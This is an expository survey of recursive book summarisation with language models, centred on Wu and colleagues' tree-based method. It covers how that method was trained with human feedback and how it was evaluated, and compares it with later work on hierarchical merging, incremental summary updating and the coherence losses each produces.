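Wu and colleagues report about 200 leaf tasks for an average book, or 120,000 tokens at 600 tokens per task. For a book of this length, the model summarises the first ten passages, then combines those ten summaries into one height-1 summary in call 11. It then moves on to the eleventh passage. After seven groups of ten, call 78 combines the seven height-1 summaries into the first height-2 summary. The model continues this way through the rest of the book and produces the final summary in call 224.

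| Height | Depth | Number of tasks | Longest input to one task | Limit on the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (leaf) | 3 | 200 | 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 10 summaries, 1,280 tokens | 192 tokens |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 summaries, 1,344 tokens | 384 tokens |
| 3 (top) | 0 | 1 | 3 summaries, 1,152 tokens | 384 tokens |

The final summary has at most 384 tokens, or about 280 words, roughly a three-hundredth of the book's length. To judge it, a labeller has to read at most 1,152 tokens of lower-level summaries instead of the novel's 120,000 tokens. Longer books need more tasks and sometimes another level, but the tasks themselves don't get longer, so the same model can summarise a book of any length, including books longer than any it trained on.

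A shorter text needs fewer levels. *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, a newsletter item from Dynamically Typed, gives the figures for *Romeo and Juliet* from OpenAI's demonstration page. In 80 calls, the model reduced the play's 25,433 words to 72 leaf summaries totaling 5,809 words, then to seven summaries totaling 692 words, and finally to one of 116 words. The page shows every intermediate summary, so a reader can trace a statement in the final version back to the passage it came from. OpenAI lists this among the advantages of decomposition. It also helps readers find the step that introduced an error.

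### Previous context

A passage from the middle of a novel is hard to summarise without knowing who the characters are. The program therefore places earlier summaries in front of the text, in order, taken from the same depth of the tree. Wu and colleagues call these the previous context. The full input consists of the previous context, a dividing line, the text to summarise, and the phrase "TL;DR:", after which the model writes its summary. (A figure caption in their paper says that the earlier summaries come from the same height, but the main text and the code use depth. The two differ only when some branches of the tree are taller than others.)

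The 2,048-token window limits how much previous context fits. In a leaf task, the passage takes up about 600 tokens and the new summary needs up to 128, which leaves about 1,320. That is enough for ten full-length earlier summaries, which cover the preceding 6,000 tokens, or 5 percent of a 120,000-token book. A task at height 1 with ten summaries to combine has 576 tokens left, enough for three earlier summaries that together cover 15 percent of the book. These figures are minimums because most summaries are shorter than the limit. When the previous context is too long, the program drops the oldest part.

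A leaf task late in the book comes with a fairly detailed account of the preceding pages but nothing about the opening chapters. A short summary of those chapters exists by then, but it is higher in the tree, and the program only supplies summaries from the same depth.

Early in the project, Wu and colleagues found that previous context made a model trained by behavioural cloning better at predicting human-written summaries. Including the preceding text itself worked less well, even though it contains more information, because the models' context windows were too short for them to make use of it.

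The policy's summaries also have to read well one after another, because they may be joined together as the input to a higher-level task or as the previous context for a later one. Labellers therefore wanted each summary to continue smoothly from the end of the previous context.

### A fixed division and a single model

Because the program divides the text, every task in the tree has the same form, whether its input is prose from the novel or a series of summaries. Wu and colleagues first tried separate models for heights 0 and 1. A single model worked better, and they used one for all heights from then on.

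A fixed division ignores what the book says. If a character reappears after 30 chapters, the program cannot look up who that character is. Wu and colleagues left open whether a model could learn to divide hard real tasks. Later work suggests that it can for some tasks. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long input in a programming environment, where the model writes code to inspect it, cut it up and call a model on the pieces. On a test with inputs of 131,000 tokens, where the answers depend on nearly every line, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 44 percent alone and 56 percent with this method. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model with eight billion parameters on 1,000 examples of such behaviour, which improved its results by a median of 28 percent across four tests. None of the tests involved summarising a novel, so they don't show that a learned division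 would beat the fixed one on books.

### The training loop

Training repeats a cycle of four steps:

1. The program divides books into trees, and the best available model writes the lower summaries that the higher tasks need as input.
2. The program picks a task from a tree.
3. A labeller either writes a summary for that task, as a demonstration, or compares summaries written by the current policy.
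4. The team trains on the new data. Demonstrations go into behavioural cloning. Comparisons go into a reward model, and the policy then trains against it with a KL penalty, as in the Reddit study.

People could in principle write the lower summaries in the first step, but that would cost far too much. The best available model sometimes differed by height in the tree. For example, a policy trained with reinforcement learning sometimes wrote the best summaries at height 0, while a supervised policy still wrote the best ones at height 1.

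The first and third steps use different temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely token. When building trees, Wu and colleagues used the temperatures that labellers had rated best. On leaf tasks, these were around 0.3 for the 175-billion-parameter supervised model and around 0.6 for the 6-billion-parameter one. When collecting comparisons, they typically used 1, which makes the summaries more likely to differ enough to be worth comparing.

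The policy usually wrote three summaries of the same input, and the labeller compared all three pairs after reading the input once. This took 10 to 15 minutes, about as long as writing one demonstration. The three comparisons are not fully independent, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C will almost always prefer A to C. The team briefly tried the same approach with demonstrations, but the summaries that one person wrote in quick succession were very similar.

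The project began with demonstrations and then went through many rounds of comparisons, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. In each round, Wu and colleagues trained the supervised models and the reward models on all the data collected so far. For most of the project, a reinforcement-learning run lasted 150,000 episodes, and some runs went up to 200,000. Each episode was one summary with its reward. Most runs used a KL penalty weight of 0.02, compared with 0.05 in the main runs of Stiennon and colleagues. Wu and colleagues chose 0.02 informally, to keep the policy's drift within a range they considered reasonable.

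### Starting at the bottom of the tree

The passage in a leaf task comes from the book and stays the same throughout training. The input to a composition task is text that a model wrote, so it is only as good as that model's leaf summaries, and it changes whenever the model does. If labellers had worked on composition tasks early in training, they would have been comparing summaries of incoherent text. Wu and colleagues therefore trained on the lower and earlier tasks first, in three stages.

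The researchers began training on the first leaves, which are the 10 to 13 leaf tasks at the start of each book. They then moved on to the first subtree, which adds the composition task that combines the leaf summaries, and finally to tasks from the full tree. They moved on whenever they judged the model "good enough" at the earlier tasks, without a fixed criterion.

This order saved a great deal of computation and labelling time. In the example above, the first subtree has 11 of the 224 tasks and covers the first 5 percent of the book. For much of the project, the team did not have to run the model on the rest. By the end of the second stage, the policy could already summarise whole books, although it had trained only on their opening pages. Further training on leaf tasks also generally improved ratings at height 1.

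In the third stage, the program chose tasks for labellers by picking a depth at random, then a task at that depth. In the 224-task example, this would select the top task a quarter of the time and each leaf only once in 800 draws. Without this rule, nearly nine out of ten labels would have gone to leaf tasks and very few to the tasks that produce the final summary.

### Every task has its own reward

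Reinforcement learning needs inputs for the policy to practise on, and the way the team supplied them changed with the curriculum:

- For the first leaves, the policy summarised the opening passages of a book in order. Each summary it wrote became part of the previous context for the next passage.
- For the first subtree, it did the same and then combined its own leaf summaries in the composition task.
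- For the full tree, the program picked a random depth and a random composition task at that depth. The policy first wrote the summaries one level down that this task needed, and then combined them. Everything below that level came from a tree that the initial model, or sometimes an older one, had written in advance.

In the third arrangement, only about a third of the practice tasks were leaf tasks, a much smaller share than when the model summarises a real book.

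In all three arrangements, each task is a separate episode and is rewarded only for its own summary, so the result of a composition task does not change the reward for the leaf summaries it used. Suppose a passage briefly mentions that the gardener has kept a key. If the reward model gives a higher score to a summary that leaves this out, the policy learns to leave it out, even if the key solves the mystery 200 pages later.

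The rule follows from the data. Labellers judged individual summaries, so the reward model can estimate how good a leaf summary is, but nobody judged how much it contributed to the summary of the book. Wu and colleagues saw arguments for and against single-task episodes and did not claim they were best. With longer episodes, the policy would train on inputs more like those it receives when summarising a real book. But it would complete fewer trees for the same amount of computation, and the reward model would have to score texts less like those it had trained on.

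A more recent experiment with another kind of summary suggests that ignoring later steps can hurt performance. In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read scientific papers in chunks of 500 tokens while revising a single running summary of at most 500 tokens. A second model then answered multiple-choice questions using only the final summary, and lost points for wrong guesses. During training, each revision earned a score for how much it helped to predict the correct answers and how closely it followed from the material just read. Scores from later revisions also counted, at a discount, towards earlier ones.

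The full system, which added a reward for the final answers, scored 66 percent. In another version, Jeong and colleagues generated eight candidate revisions at each step, kept the one with the best immediate score, and trained a model to imitate those choices. It scored 29 percent, slightly less than the 31 percent the same model scored without any of this training. The gap between 66 and 29 overstates the effect of looking ahead, because the full system also had the reward for final answers. A version without that reward, which still passed scores back from later revisions, reached 50 percent. Comparing it with the 29 percent version is still imperfect, because one used reinforcement learning and the other imitation. Ignoring later steps may also do less harm in a tree of summaries, where a new summary never overwrites an old one. In both designs, though, a detail that the model leaves out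 of an early summary is unavailable to every later step that depends on that summary.

### What labellers looked for

Labellers used the same written guidelines for demonstrations and comparisons. There were three main criteria:

- Coverage: the summary includes the important information and leaves out minor details. Labellers penalised both omissions and padding.
- Accuracy: everything in the summary faithfully reflects the text it summarises. The later literature usually calls this faithfulness.
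- Coherence: someone who has not read the text can follow the summary without finding it confusing or ambiguous.

A fourth criterion, abstraction, applied mainly to the higher tasks. Where possible, a summary should describe larger developments and themes instead of listing events. Labellers decided for themselves how much weight to give abstraction.

The guidelines also covered style. Summaries should use the present tense, make clear whom each pronoun refers to, and start a new line when the scene changes. Writers should mark anything they are unsure of with a remark in square brackets, such as "[maybe]". This is useful in a tree because it shows the labeller or policy at the next level which statements are uncertain.

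Because length had inflated preferences in the Reddit study, Wu and colleagues told labellers to judge each summary relative to its length. When comparing a 100-token summary with a 200-token one, labellers imagined that each writer had been given exactly that many tokens and chose the summary that used them better. Labellers writing demonstrations received varying target lengths, roughly between 100 and 200 tokens, to teach the policy to write summaries of different lengths. Wu and colleagues report that length then had an insignificant effect on judged quality, so they did not need the statistical correction that Stiennon and colleagues had used.

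Besides choosing the better summary, labellers rated each one from 1 to 7 overall and on the main criteria. For composition tasks, they also rated the coherence of the input. The ratings helped the team monitor progress and diagnose problems, while the comparisons provided the reward.

### Judging a summary against its input

Labellers judged a summary only against the text the model had received. In a composition task, that text was a series of model-written summaries, which labellers did not check against the book. If a leaf summary wrongly stated that the butler stole the ring, a height-1 summary that repeated the error would count as accurate, while one that named the real thief would count as inaccurate because nothing in its input supported the claim.

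The reward for the top task therefore measures how well the policy condenses the summaries just below it. It measures the quality of the book summary only if all the lower summaries are sound. Wu and colleagues describe an alternative they found appealing, in which the task at every level would be to summarise the corresponding part of the book itself. The lower summaries would serve as an aid, and a labeller who found them confusing or contradictory could look at the original. The top-level reward would then measure how well the policy summarised the book. They thought this might have reduced the build-up of errors from level to level, particularly if the model could also answer questions about the text.

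They gave three reasons for choosing the simpler version. Their models' context windows were too short to fit much of the original text alongside the summaries. The alternative would also have complicated their software and made the labellers' work somewhat harder. The first reason matters much less now because context windows have grown since 2021. The last still applies, because a labeller who often goes back to the book loses some of the time that decomposition saves.

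This choice also weakens the link with recursive reward modelling, in which helper models assist a person who is judging the actual task. In the book project, lower-level summaries helped labellers by replacing a long text with a short one, but the labellers could not tell when those summaries were wrong.

### Differences from iterated amplification

The book project most resembles iterated amplification when a labeller writes a demonstration for a composition task. The labeller uses several outputs of the current model to write the answer, and the model learns to imitate it. The two otherwise differ in several ways.

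Because the book project fixes the division in advance, a labeller cannot ask further questions. Christiano and colleagues also consider questions about material too long for one person to read, such as a hundred-page design document. They suggest letting the person look at small parts of it as needed, but the rule of judging against the direct input does not allow this.

Wu and colleagues start training with the leaf tasks, while amplification uses the whole tree from the beginning. They also rely mainly on comparisons and a learned reward. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their amplification experiments, but expected many important applications to use a learned reward.

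The largest difference is that a model trained by amplification no longer needs the tree of subquestions once training is over, while the book policy still needs its tree every time. The amplified model may solve the problem in a completely different way, including by treating it as a whole. The book policy makes some 224 separate calls for an average novel, and no single call takes in the whole story. Wu and colleagues considered training one model to go straight from book to summary. It would have needed a very large context window, and they expected it to save little computation in use, since most of the computation already goes into processing the original text at the leaves.

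### Practical choices and mistakes

Wu and colleagues started each reinforcement learning run from the most recent supervised model, after finding that continuing from the previous run's policy narrowed the range of outputs in unhelpful ways. At one point the policy strongly favoured summaries that began "[X] reflects", where X was a character's name. They also measured the KL penalty from the supervised model, because a habit like this one would have incurred no penalty if measured from a policy that already had it. Starting again does not discard the human feedback on earlier policies, because those comparisons remain in the reward model's training data.

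Wu and colleagues tried a similar shortcut with the reward models, starting each one from the previous model and training it only on newer data. This saved computation, but they could not tell whether it made the results better or worse. In another experiment, labellers highlighted the places where a summary was inaccurate, incoherent or incomplete. Training a reward model on these highlights first did not improve it, but the researchers considered the test very exploratory and remained interested in the idea.

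The researchers list two mistakes, the first of which was making the leaf tasks too long. Reward modelling worked less well on these tasks, where summaries had up to 128 tokens, than it had on Reddit posts, where they had fewer than 48. Because every higher task depends on the leaves, the researchers concluded that smaller leaf tasks might have produced signs of success much sooner. Smaller leaves would also have required more calls and possibly more levels for each book, but they did not measure this increase.

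The second mistake concerned the first leaves. Labellers usually worked through all the opening passages of a book in one sitting, which saved time because they already knew the story so far. But they had read the earlier passages in full, while the policy had only summaries, so they could draw on details missing from the policy's input. For a period, the reward model also received two summaries with different previous contexts, although the labeller had compared them given the same context. Wu and colleagues did not expect the labellers' extra knowledge to have affected the study's conclusions. They counted the arrangement as a mistake because it complicated their software and gave people and the model slightly different tasks.

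## How good were the book summaries, and what did reinforcement learning add?

The final test needed people who had read entire books that the model could not have memorised. Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 according to Goodreads, a website where readers rate books. They were published too late to appear in GPT-3's pretraining data.

Two labellers read each book and each wrote a summary, then rated the other's summary and the models' summaries from 1 to 7. The models had either 6 billion or 175 billion parameters. At each size, one policy was trained by behavioural cloning on tasks from the whole tree, one by reinforcement learning on the first subtree, and one by reinforcement learning on the whole tree. Each policy wrote three summaries of every book, 120 in total. Labellers agreed nearly 80 percent of the time about which of two model summaries was better.

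### Ratings for whole books

Over 5 percent of the best 175-billion-parameter model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, which OpenAI describes as similar to the average human-written summary, and over 15 percent scored 5. The paper's abstract gives the first figure as about 5 percent of books. That share could differ, because 5 percent of the 120 summaries is six, and those six could come from two books or from six. On average, the model's summaries were still significantly worse than the labellers' own. They also scored well below the model's summaries for individual tasks in the tree, because errors from every level carry into the final summary.

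Wu and colleagues published example summaries at each score. One that earned a 6 summarises Ann Napolitano's *Dear Edward*, about a boy who alone survives a plane crash. It covers the crash, his life with his aunt and uncle, the money he receives and gives away, and his visit to the crash site. In the model's version, a man called Mark writes to tell Edward that he has left him $7.3 million. According to the best human summary, Mark was a passenger on the plane and the money came through his brother. Labellers still gave the model's summary a 6 for accuracy.

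A summary of Suzanne Redfearn's *In an Instant* received a 2. The novel's narrator, Finn, dies in a car crash and watches over her family as a ghost. The model left out Finn and wrote that a character called Mo died in the crash and later appeared at a wedding.

The model's summaries of non-fiction were rated higher than its summaries of fiction. The six non-fiction books among the 40 ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th by average rating of the model summaries. Wu and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence, but it is unlikely to be luck. If the type of book made no difference, all six would land in the top 11 about once in 8,000 tries. Novels may be harder to summarize, as the researchers expected when they chose them. Pretraining may also have helped, because the six include autobiographies by Barack Obama and the actor Matthew McConaughey, and GPT-3's pretraining data probably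 covered much of their lives even though it did not contain the books.

### Reinforcement learning against imitation

Among the 175-billion-parameter models, the policies trained with reinforcement learning scored significantly higher than the one trained only by behavioural cloning. The improvement was smaller at 6 billion parameters. The difference could be large in individual cases. One summary of *Dear Edward* by a behavioural cloning model consists almost entirely of a single repeated sentence about the boy's fame, and labellers gave it a 1. Training on the whole tree did no better than training on the first subtree, which surprised the team.

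The test was slightly generous to behavioural cloning. Wu and colleagues ran the cloned policies at three temperatures on the 40 books and reported the best result for each, to avoid understating their baseline. However, the reinforcement-learning policies used far more human labels, because they started from a cloned policy and then also trained on comparisons. The whole-book ratings therefore don't distinguish the effect of the method from that of the extra data.

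Wu and colleagues also had no end-to-end baseline, a model trained directly on pairs of whole books and summaries. They thought one was probably infeasible with simple methods. Apart from the labelling cost, the model would have had to work out which parts of a very long text mattered for each part of the summary. Because every policy in the test used a tree, the ratings do not show whether decomposition made the summaries better or worse than direct training would have.

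### Ten thousand demonstrations or ten thousand comparisons?

Wu and colleagues ran a separate experiment to test whether comparisons were more useful than the same number of demonstrations. The Reddit study had left this question open, so this time the same trained labellers produced both kinds of data. To save labelling time, they used only the first leaves of each book and 6-billion-parameter models.

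The team trained three policies by behavioural cloning, on about 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations. For each of the first two, they then collected roughly as many comparisons of its summaries as it had demonstrations. They used these comparisons to train a reward model and ran a single round of reinforcement learning.

With 10,000 labels, training on an even mix of demonstrations and comparisons worked about as well as training on demonstrations alone, but with 20,000 the mix worked significantly better. Behavioural cloning had begun to show diminishing returns, so additional labels helped more if they were comparisons.

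Comparisons are also quicker to collect. A demonstration took 6.5 minutes including the reading, while a comparison took about 1.8, because labellers usually made three for each passage they read. Applying these times to the experiment gives the following totals:

| Training data | Approximate labelling time | Quality of the leaf summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations | 1,080 hours | About equal to the next row |
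| 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | 690 hours | About equal to the row above |
| 20,000 demonstrations | 2,170 hours | Worse than the next row |
| 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | 1,380 hours | Best of the four |

Even where the two schemes produced equally good summaries, the mix took about a third less of the labellers' time. This is surprising, because a comparison gives the model at most one bit of information, while a written summary may give it thousands. A likely explanation is that much of a demonstration repeats what the policy can already do, whereas a comparison concerns a difference between two of the policy's own summaries.

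The experiment is limited to one size of model, one kind of task and one round of reinforcement learning. It also includes no policy trained on comparisons alone, so it does not show whether the demonstrations were necessary.

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, split training sets of 100 to 20,000 examples between demonstrations and preferences on four tasks, including summarising Reddit posts. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model. Below 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. Above that, increasing the share of preference data usually helped. On Reddit summaries, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as training on 20,000, three quarters of them demonstrations.

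Leaving out demonstrations worked poorly, especially in mathematics, where the untrained model often gave an answer with no working. Spending even a tenth of the budget on demonstrations fixed most of this. The threshold of 1,000 is well below the 5,000 to 10,000 at which Wu and colleagues found the two kinds of label equally useful, but the models, tasks and training methods all differ, so neither number should be taken as a general rule.

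The exact split of the annotation budget between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may not matter much. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, repeated the comparison with models of up to 14 billion parameters. For most tasks, between 55 and 75 percent of the range of possible splits scored within 10 percent of the best. A good range found on a small model usually worked on a larger one too, so finding it takes little compute.

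This doesn't necessarily contradict Raghavendra and colleagues. If scores rise slowly as data accumulates, a split can lose only a few percent in score and still waste much of the labelling budget. Wang and colleagues scored summaries by ROUGE, so readers could find the summaries noticeably worse even when the score is within 10 percent of the best.

### BookSum

Wu and colleagues used the Goodreads ratings to compare their policies with people and with each other, and BookSum to compare them with other systems. The policies' final summaries were much shorter than BookSum's reference summaries, so the researchers joined the summaries from one level below the top.

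| System | ROUGE-1 (single words) | ROUGE-2 (pairs of words) | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion parameters, fine-tuned on BookSum | 39.5 | 7.7 | 13.8 | 0.060 |
| 6 billion parameters, whole tree | 36.8 | 7.2 | 14.8 | 0.125 |
| 175 billion parameters, whole tree | 41.5 | 10.5 | 16.9 | 0.182 |
| 175 billion parameters, first subtree | 43.2 | 10.6 | 17.1 | 0.178 |
| Extractive oracle | 46.6 | 9.2 | 18.3 | 0.082 |

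ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that a summary and its reference contain in the same order. BERTScore uses a language model's internal representations of words, so a synonym can count as a near match. Both larger policies beat the fine-tuned T5 on every measure. Their summaries averaged 719 and 806 tokens, compared with 1,167 for the reference summaries, and shorter texts tend to get slightly higher BERTScores. Correcting for length lowered both policies' BERTScores to 0.174, still nearly three times the T5 figure.

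These were the best results on BookSum at the time, but it is hard to say what produced them. The larger policies had 16 times as many parameters as T5, and the 6-billion-parameter policy did worse than T5 on single words and word pairs. The BookSum results also include no cloned policy, so they don't show what reinforcement learning added.

### Answering questions from a summary

A good summary should let someone answer questions about the book. NarrativeQA contains questions and answers about books and film scripts, written from Wikipedia's plot summaries. In its harder version, a system has to answer from the full text. Wu and colleagues replaced the full text with summaries from their summarization model and gave them to UnifiedQA, an existing question-answering model with three billion parameters. They didn't train either model for the task.

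Once again, lower-level summaries were more useful than the final one, as expected, because they keep more detail. Answers based on the final summary scored 18.5 on ROUGE-L, while answers based on the summaries one level down scored 21.0, or 21.6 with the policy trained on the first subtree.

The researchers claim a state-of-the-art result on NarrativeQA in the paper's abstract, but their table includes an earlier system by Izacard and Grave that scored 32.0 with about a hundredth of the parameters. After learning of better prior work, OpenAI amended its announcement to call the results "competitive". The researchers also found that smaller versions of UnifiedQA did substantially worse with the same summaries. They took this to mean that the question-answering model was the main bottleneck, so the gap to Izacard and Grave's system does not only measure what the summaries left out.

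A summary written without knowing the question will often omit the answer. Wu and colleagues therefore added the question to the input at every step of the tree and asked the policy to answer it, or else to summarise the relevant information. They checked 100 of the resulting top-level texts themselves. The question could be answered correctly from 29 of them, and the answer was partly there or could be inferred in another 8. With ordinary summaries, 10 gave a correct answer and 12 gave a partial or inferable one.

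The policy had never been trained to answer questions, so nearly tripling the number of clear answers is a promising result for such a simple change. It suggests that much of the missing information was lost because the steps in the tree didn't have the question when choosing what to keep. However, the program must run the entire tree again for each question. For 30 questions about a 224-task book, that means 6,720 calls to the model, instead of 224 plus the short calls that read answers from a finished summary. The answers also tended to include unrelated pieces of plot.

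The researchers noticed that a substantial share of NarrativeQA's questions seemed to be about a different book from the one supplied. No system can answer those questions from the text, so all the scores are probably somewhat low. In 2025, Bonomo and colleagues released LiteraryQA, a set of corrected question-answer pairs covering part of the collection. *Storyline Trees* (2026) uses this set.

### What the model already knew

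Before settling on UnifiedQA, Wu and colleagues tried answering the questions with the original GPT-3, showing it a few examples first. Even without a summary, it beat every published system on three of the four measures and came very close on ROUGE-L. GPT-3's pretraining data most likely included the books or text about them, so NarrativeQA mostly tests memory for a model like this.

UnifiedQA did worst with an empty summary, so the summaries helped in the main experiment. But a GPT-3 model wrote them, and some of their content may also have come from its memory. In one check, the researchers renamed many of the characters in a *Harry Potter* book. The model still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort, a name it could not have taken from the altered text.

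BookSum has the same weakness, because Wu and colleagues could not rule out that its books were in the pretraining data. After reading the trees, however, they believed that the summaries mostly followed the text. The sample summaries on OpenAI's demonstration page are of public-domain works that were definitely in the pretraining data. The Goodreads test therefore deserves much more weight than the other two, even though its result is less flattering.

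Memory is a bigger problem when testing newer models on famous books. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compares summaries made from the full text of 25 well-known books with summaries made from the model's memory of them. Model judges usually preferred the summaries made from the full text, but often preferred those made from memory for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses*, *The Divine Comedy* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*. A good summary of *Hamlet* is therefore weak evidence that a model can summarise a long text it has never seen.

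### Model and human summaries since 2025

Language models have improved a lot since 2021, and several studies from 2023 and 2024 found their summaries as good as human ones or better. The most thorough recent comparison, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), contradicts those findings. It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The human evaluation covered 1,820 texts, including 300 from Chinese web novels as well as scientific papers, news, recorded talks and European Union laws. For each text, three raters saw the source and six unlabelled summaries, five by models and one by a person. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities and ranked all six.

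Raters ranked the human summary above a model's 66 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the model and the type of text. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, meaning that the models left out more important information and made more mistakes. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than people on coherence.

Liu and colleagues think models did better in earlier studies because raters only said which summary they preferred, and people prefer fluent prose. This can't be the whole explanation, because their own raters also ranked the summaries overall and put the human ones first. Scoring informativeness and faithfulness separately may have led these raters to give both qualities more weight.

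The published human summaries might also have been in the models' training data. To check whether this affected the results, Liu and colleagues paid 81 people to write 120 new summaries without AI tools. With these summaries, the human advantage in informativeness and faithfulness grew slightly for every type of text. On the Chinese novels, it rose from 0.40 to 0.45 points for informativeness and from 0.34 to 0.38 for faithfulness.

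*LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of much shorter texts, suggests the same conclusion. Readers with expertise in machine learning rated summaries of research papers. They gave the lowest ratings to summaries written entirely by a model, and the highest to those that a person had written and a model had edited. The readers could not reliably tell how each summary had been written, but their guesses about authorship affected their ratings. This is a good reason to hide the source of each summary, as Liu and colleagues did.

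These results don't show how far the gap has closed since the Goodreads test, which used a different scale and entire books. The people who wrote Liu and colleagues' new summaries had two hours to read and summarize each text, which is far too little for a whole novel. The gap may well be wider for full-length novels. Liu and colleagues also divided the scientific papers into three groups by length and used models as judges. Humans led on informativeness by 0.18 points for the shortest papers and 0.54 for the longest. On coherence, the models led very slightly for the shortest papers, but humans led by 0.13 points for the longest.

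## Why do summaries built from parts lose coherence?

Wu and colleagues found that the summaries from the book project contained much of the important information but often read as a list of events instead of the connected account a person would write. Labellers complained that many summaries missed the essence of the story and reported disconnected minor details. One summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. In science fiction and fantasy, the model often left out how the imagined world worked. It rarely condensed a long chain of events into a single development, and it handled flashbacks and changes of scene badly.

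The model also gave too much space to early material. The researchers do not explain why, but one possible cause is that much of the training used only the opening pages of books.

The highest-rated summary of *A Promised Land* by the largest behavioural cloning model shows this loss of coherence. It reports that Obama expects politics to be brutal, then that he introduces Laura, who has breast cancer, and then that American policy in the Middle East focuses on stability and oil. A reader never learns who Laura is or what she has to do with the rest.

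Yaa Gyasi's novel *Transcendent Kingdom* moves back and forth in time. The best human summary notes this first, then tells the story in order, from the parents' youth in Ghana to the daughter's research at Stanford. The writer could do this because they knew where each episode belonged. The model would have needed to reorder the episodes too, but the tree follows the order of the pages, and a model summarising one passage may have no way to tell that it is a flashback.

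### How the connections disappear

A leaf task reduces about 600 tokens to at most 128, so the model has to drop most of the detail before processing the later text that would show which details matter. Connections between events are especially easy to lose. A quarrel in chapter 2 may explain a refusal in chapter 20, but neither passage contains both events, so neither leaf summary is likely to connect them.

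The composition tasks then compress the summaries again. If a minor detail has an even chance of surviving each step, one such detail in 16 reaches the final summary in a tree with four levels. A connection between two details needs both to survive, which happens once in 256 cases if they survive independently. The real odds depend on the book and the model, but under these assumptions a summary loses connections much faster than it loses events.

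A model can summarise every chapter well and still leave out a main theme of the book, because the details that convey the theme may each be too minor for a chapter summary. Wu and colleagues give the example of small details, spread across a book, that together imply growing love or resentment.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, express this limit as a formula. They consider systems in which several models each process a chunk of a long text and another model merges the results:

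ρ(system) = ρ(task) × ρ(merger) × ρ(chunks)

Each ρ is a ratio of two scores, and 1 means that nothing is lost.

- ρ(task) is the score an ideal merger would get from the best possible chunk results, divided by the score of the ideal answer.
- ρ(merger) compares the actual merger with the ideal one when both receive those best possible results.
- ρ(chunks) compares the actual merger's score on the real chunk results with its score on the best possible ones.

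If the three ratios are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9, the system reaches 57 percent of the ideal score. Perfect models would raise the second and third ratios to 1, but the system would still reach only 70 percent. The missing 30 percent comes from information the chunk results cannot carry, so no merger can restore it.

Better instructions can help when someone knows in advance what the merger will need. Xu and colleagues give the example of finding the second-smallest number in a long list. If each model returns only the second-smallest number in its chunk, the right answer may never reach the merger. Returning the two smallest numbers from each chunk ensures that the merger can always find it. There is no equally simple instruction for a novel, because what a chapter summary needs to keep depends on the rest of the plot.

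Another option is to let the merging step see some of the original text. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tested this with Llama 3.1 models on 194 recent novels and 151 sets of court documents. Adding source passages, or using them in place of the lower summaries, gave the best result on nearly every automatic measure, but none of their five measures concerns coherence. The method also cannot recover a passage that seemed unimportant at the start, because at each level the program chooses only from the passages it chose one level below.

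### Two ways to combine the parts

The most detailed evidence on coherence comes from *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), which compares two ways of summarising a book too long for a model's context window.

Hierarchical merging uses the book project's approach, but with written instructions instead of training. At each merge, the model combines as many neighbouring summaries as fit in its context window, with earlier merged summaries included as context. It summarises the original chunks without that context.

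In incremental updating, the model summarises the first chunk of the book, then revises that summary after reading each later chunk in order. The model tended to add material and rarely removed any, so Chang and colleagues used a separate instruction to compress the summary whenever it got too long.

Updating a running summary was expected to give more coherent results than merging separate summaries. A model that merges has to summarise the last chapters without knowing what came before, while a model that updates always has a summary of the story so far.

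GPT-4 summarised 100 recent books with both methods, in chunks of 4,096 tokens. The books averaged 190,000 tokens, and the researchers had found no published summaries of them that a model could have memorised. Four professional proofreaders read the summaries without the books, highlighted every confusing passage and wrote the question it raised. This took about 100 hours and produced 1,193 annotations, which the researchers sorted into eight types of error. The table gives the number of errors per 100 sentences.

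| Type of error | Example from a GPT-4 summary | Updating | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | A "mysterious man" introduces Proctor to "Arrivalism", but the summary never identifies him | 7.30 | 3.71 |
| Event omission | Proctor is captured on a mission to find Caeli, whose fate is left open | 4.25 | 2.27 |
| Causal omission | Proctor asks Callista about an investigation, but it is unclear why she would know anything | 2.75 | 1.21 |
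| Discontinuity | The story suddenly switches to Thea's life in a new settlement | 2.23 | 1.56 |
| Duplication | Proctor looks for money to repair a school roof, twice | 2.12 | 1.18 |
| Salience | A father's escape causes a chase on a pier, with no clear bearing on the plot | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| Inconsistency | Proctor's brother marries Cynthia, who is apparently their mother | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Language | Deborah is heartbroken "despite her love for him", when her love is the reason | 0.82 | 0.71 |

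Merging did better than updating on every error type except inconsistency, where the two methods were about equal. Annotators marked 840 errors in the updated summaries and 353 in the merged ones, or 21.9 and 12.7 per 100 sentences. Part of the difference in totals comes from length, since these rates imply that an updated summary had about 38 sentences and a merged one about 28.

The three kinds of omission make up about 65 percent of the errors under updating and 57 percent under merging. This fits the idea that compression removes the information that makes a story coherent. But missing reasons were less common than missing information about people and events, so the table does not show that causal links are lost first. Readers may also notice an unexplained character more easily than an unexplained motive.

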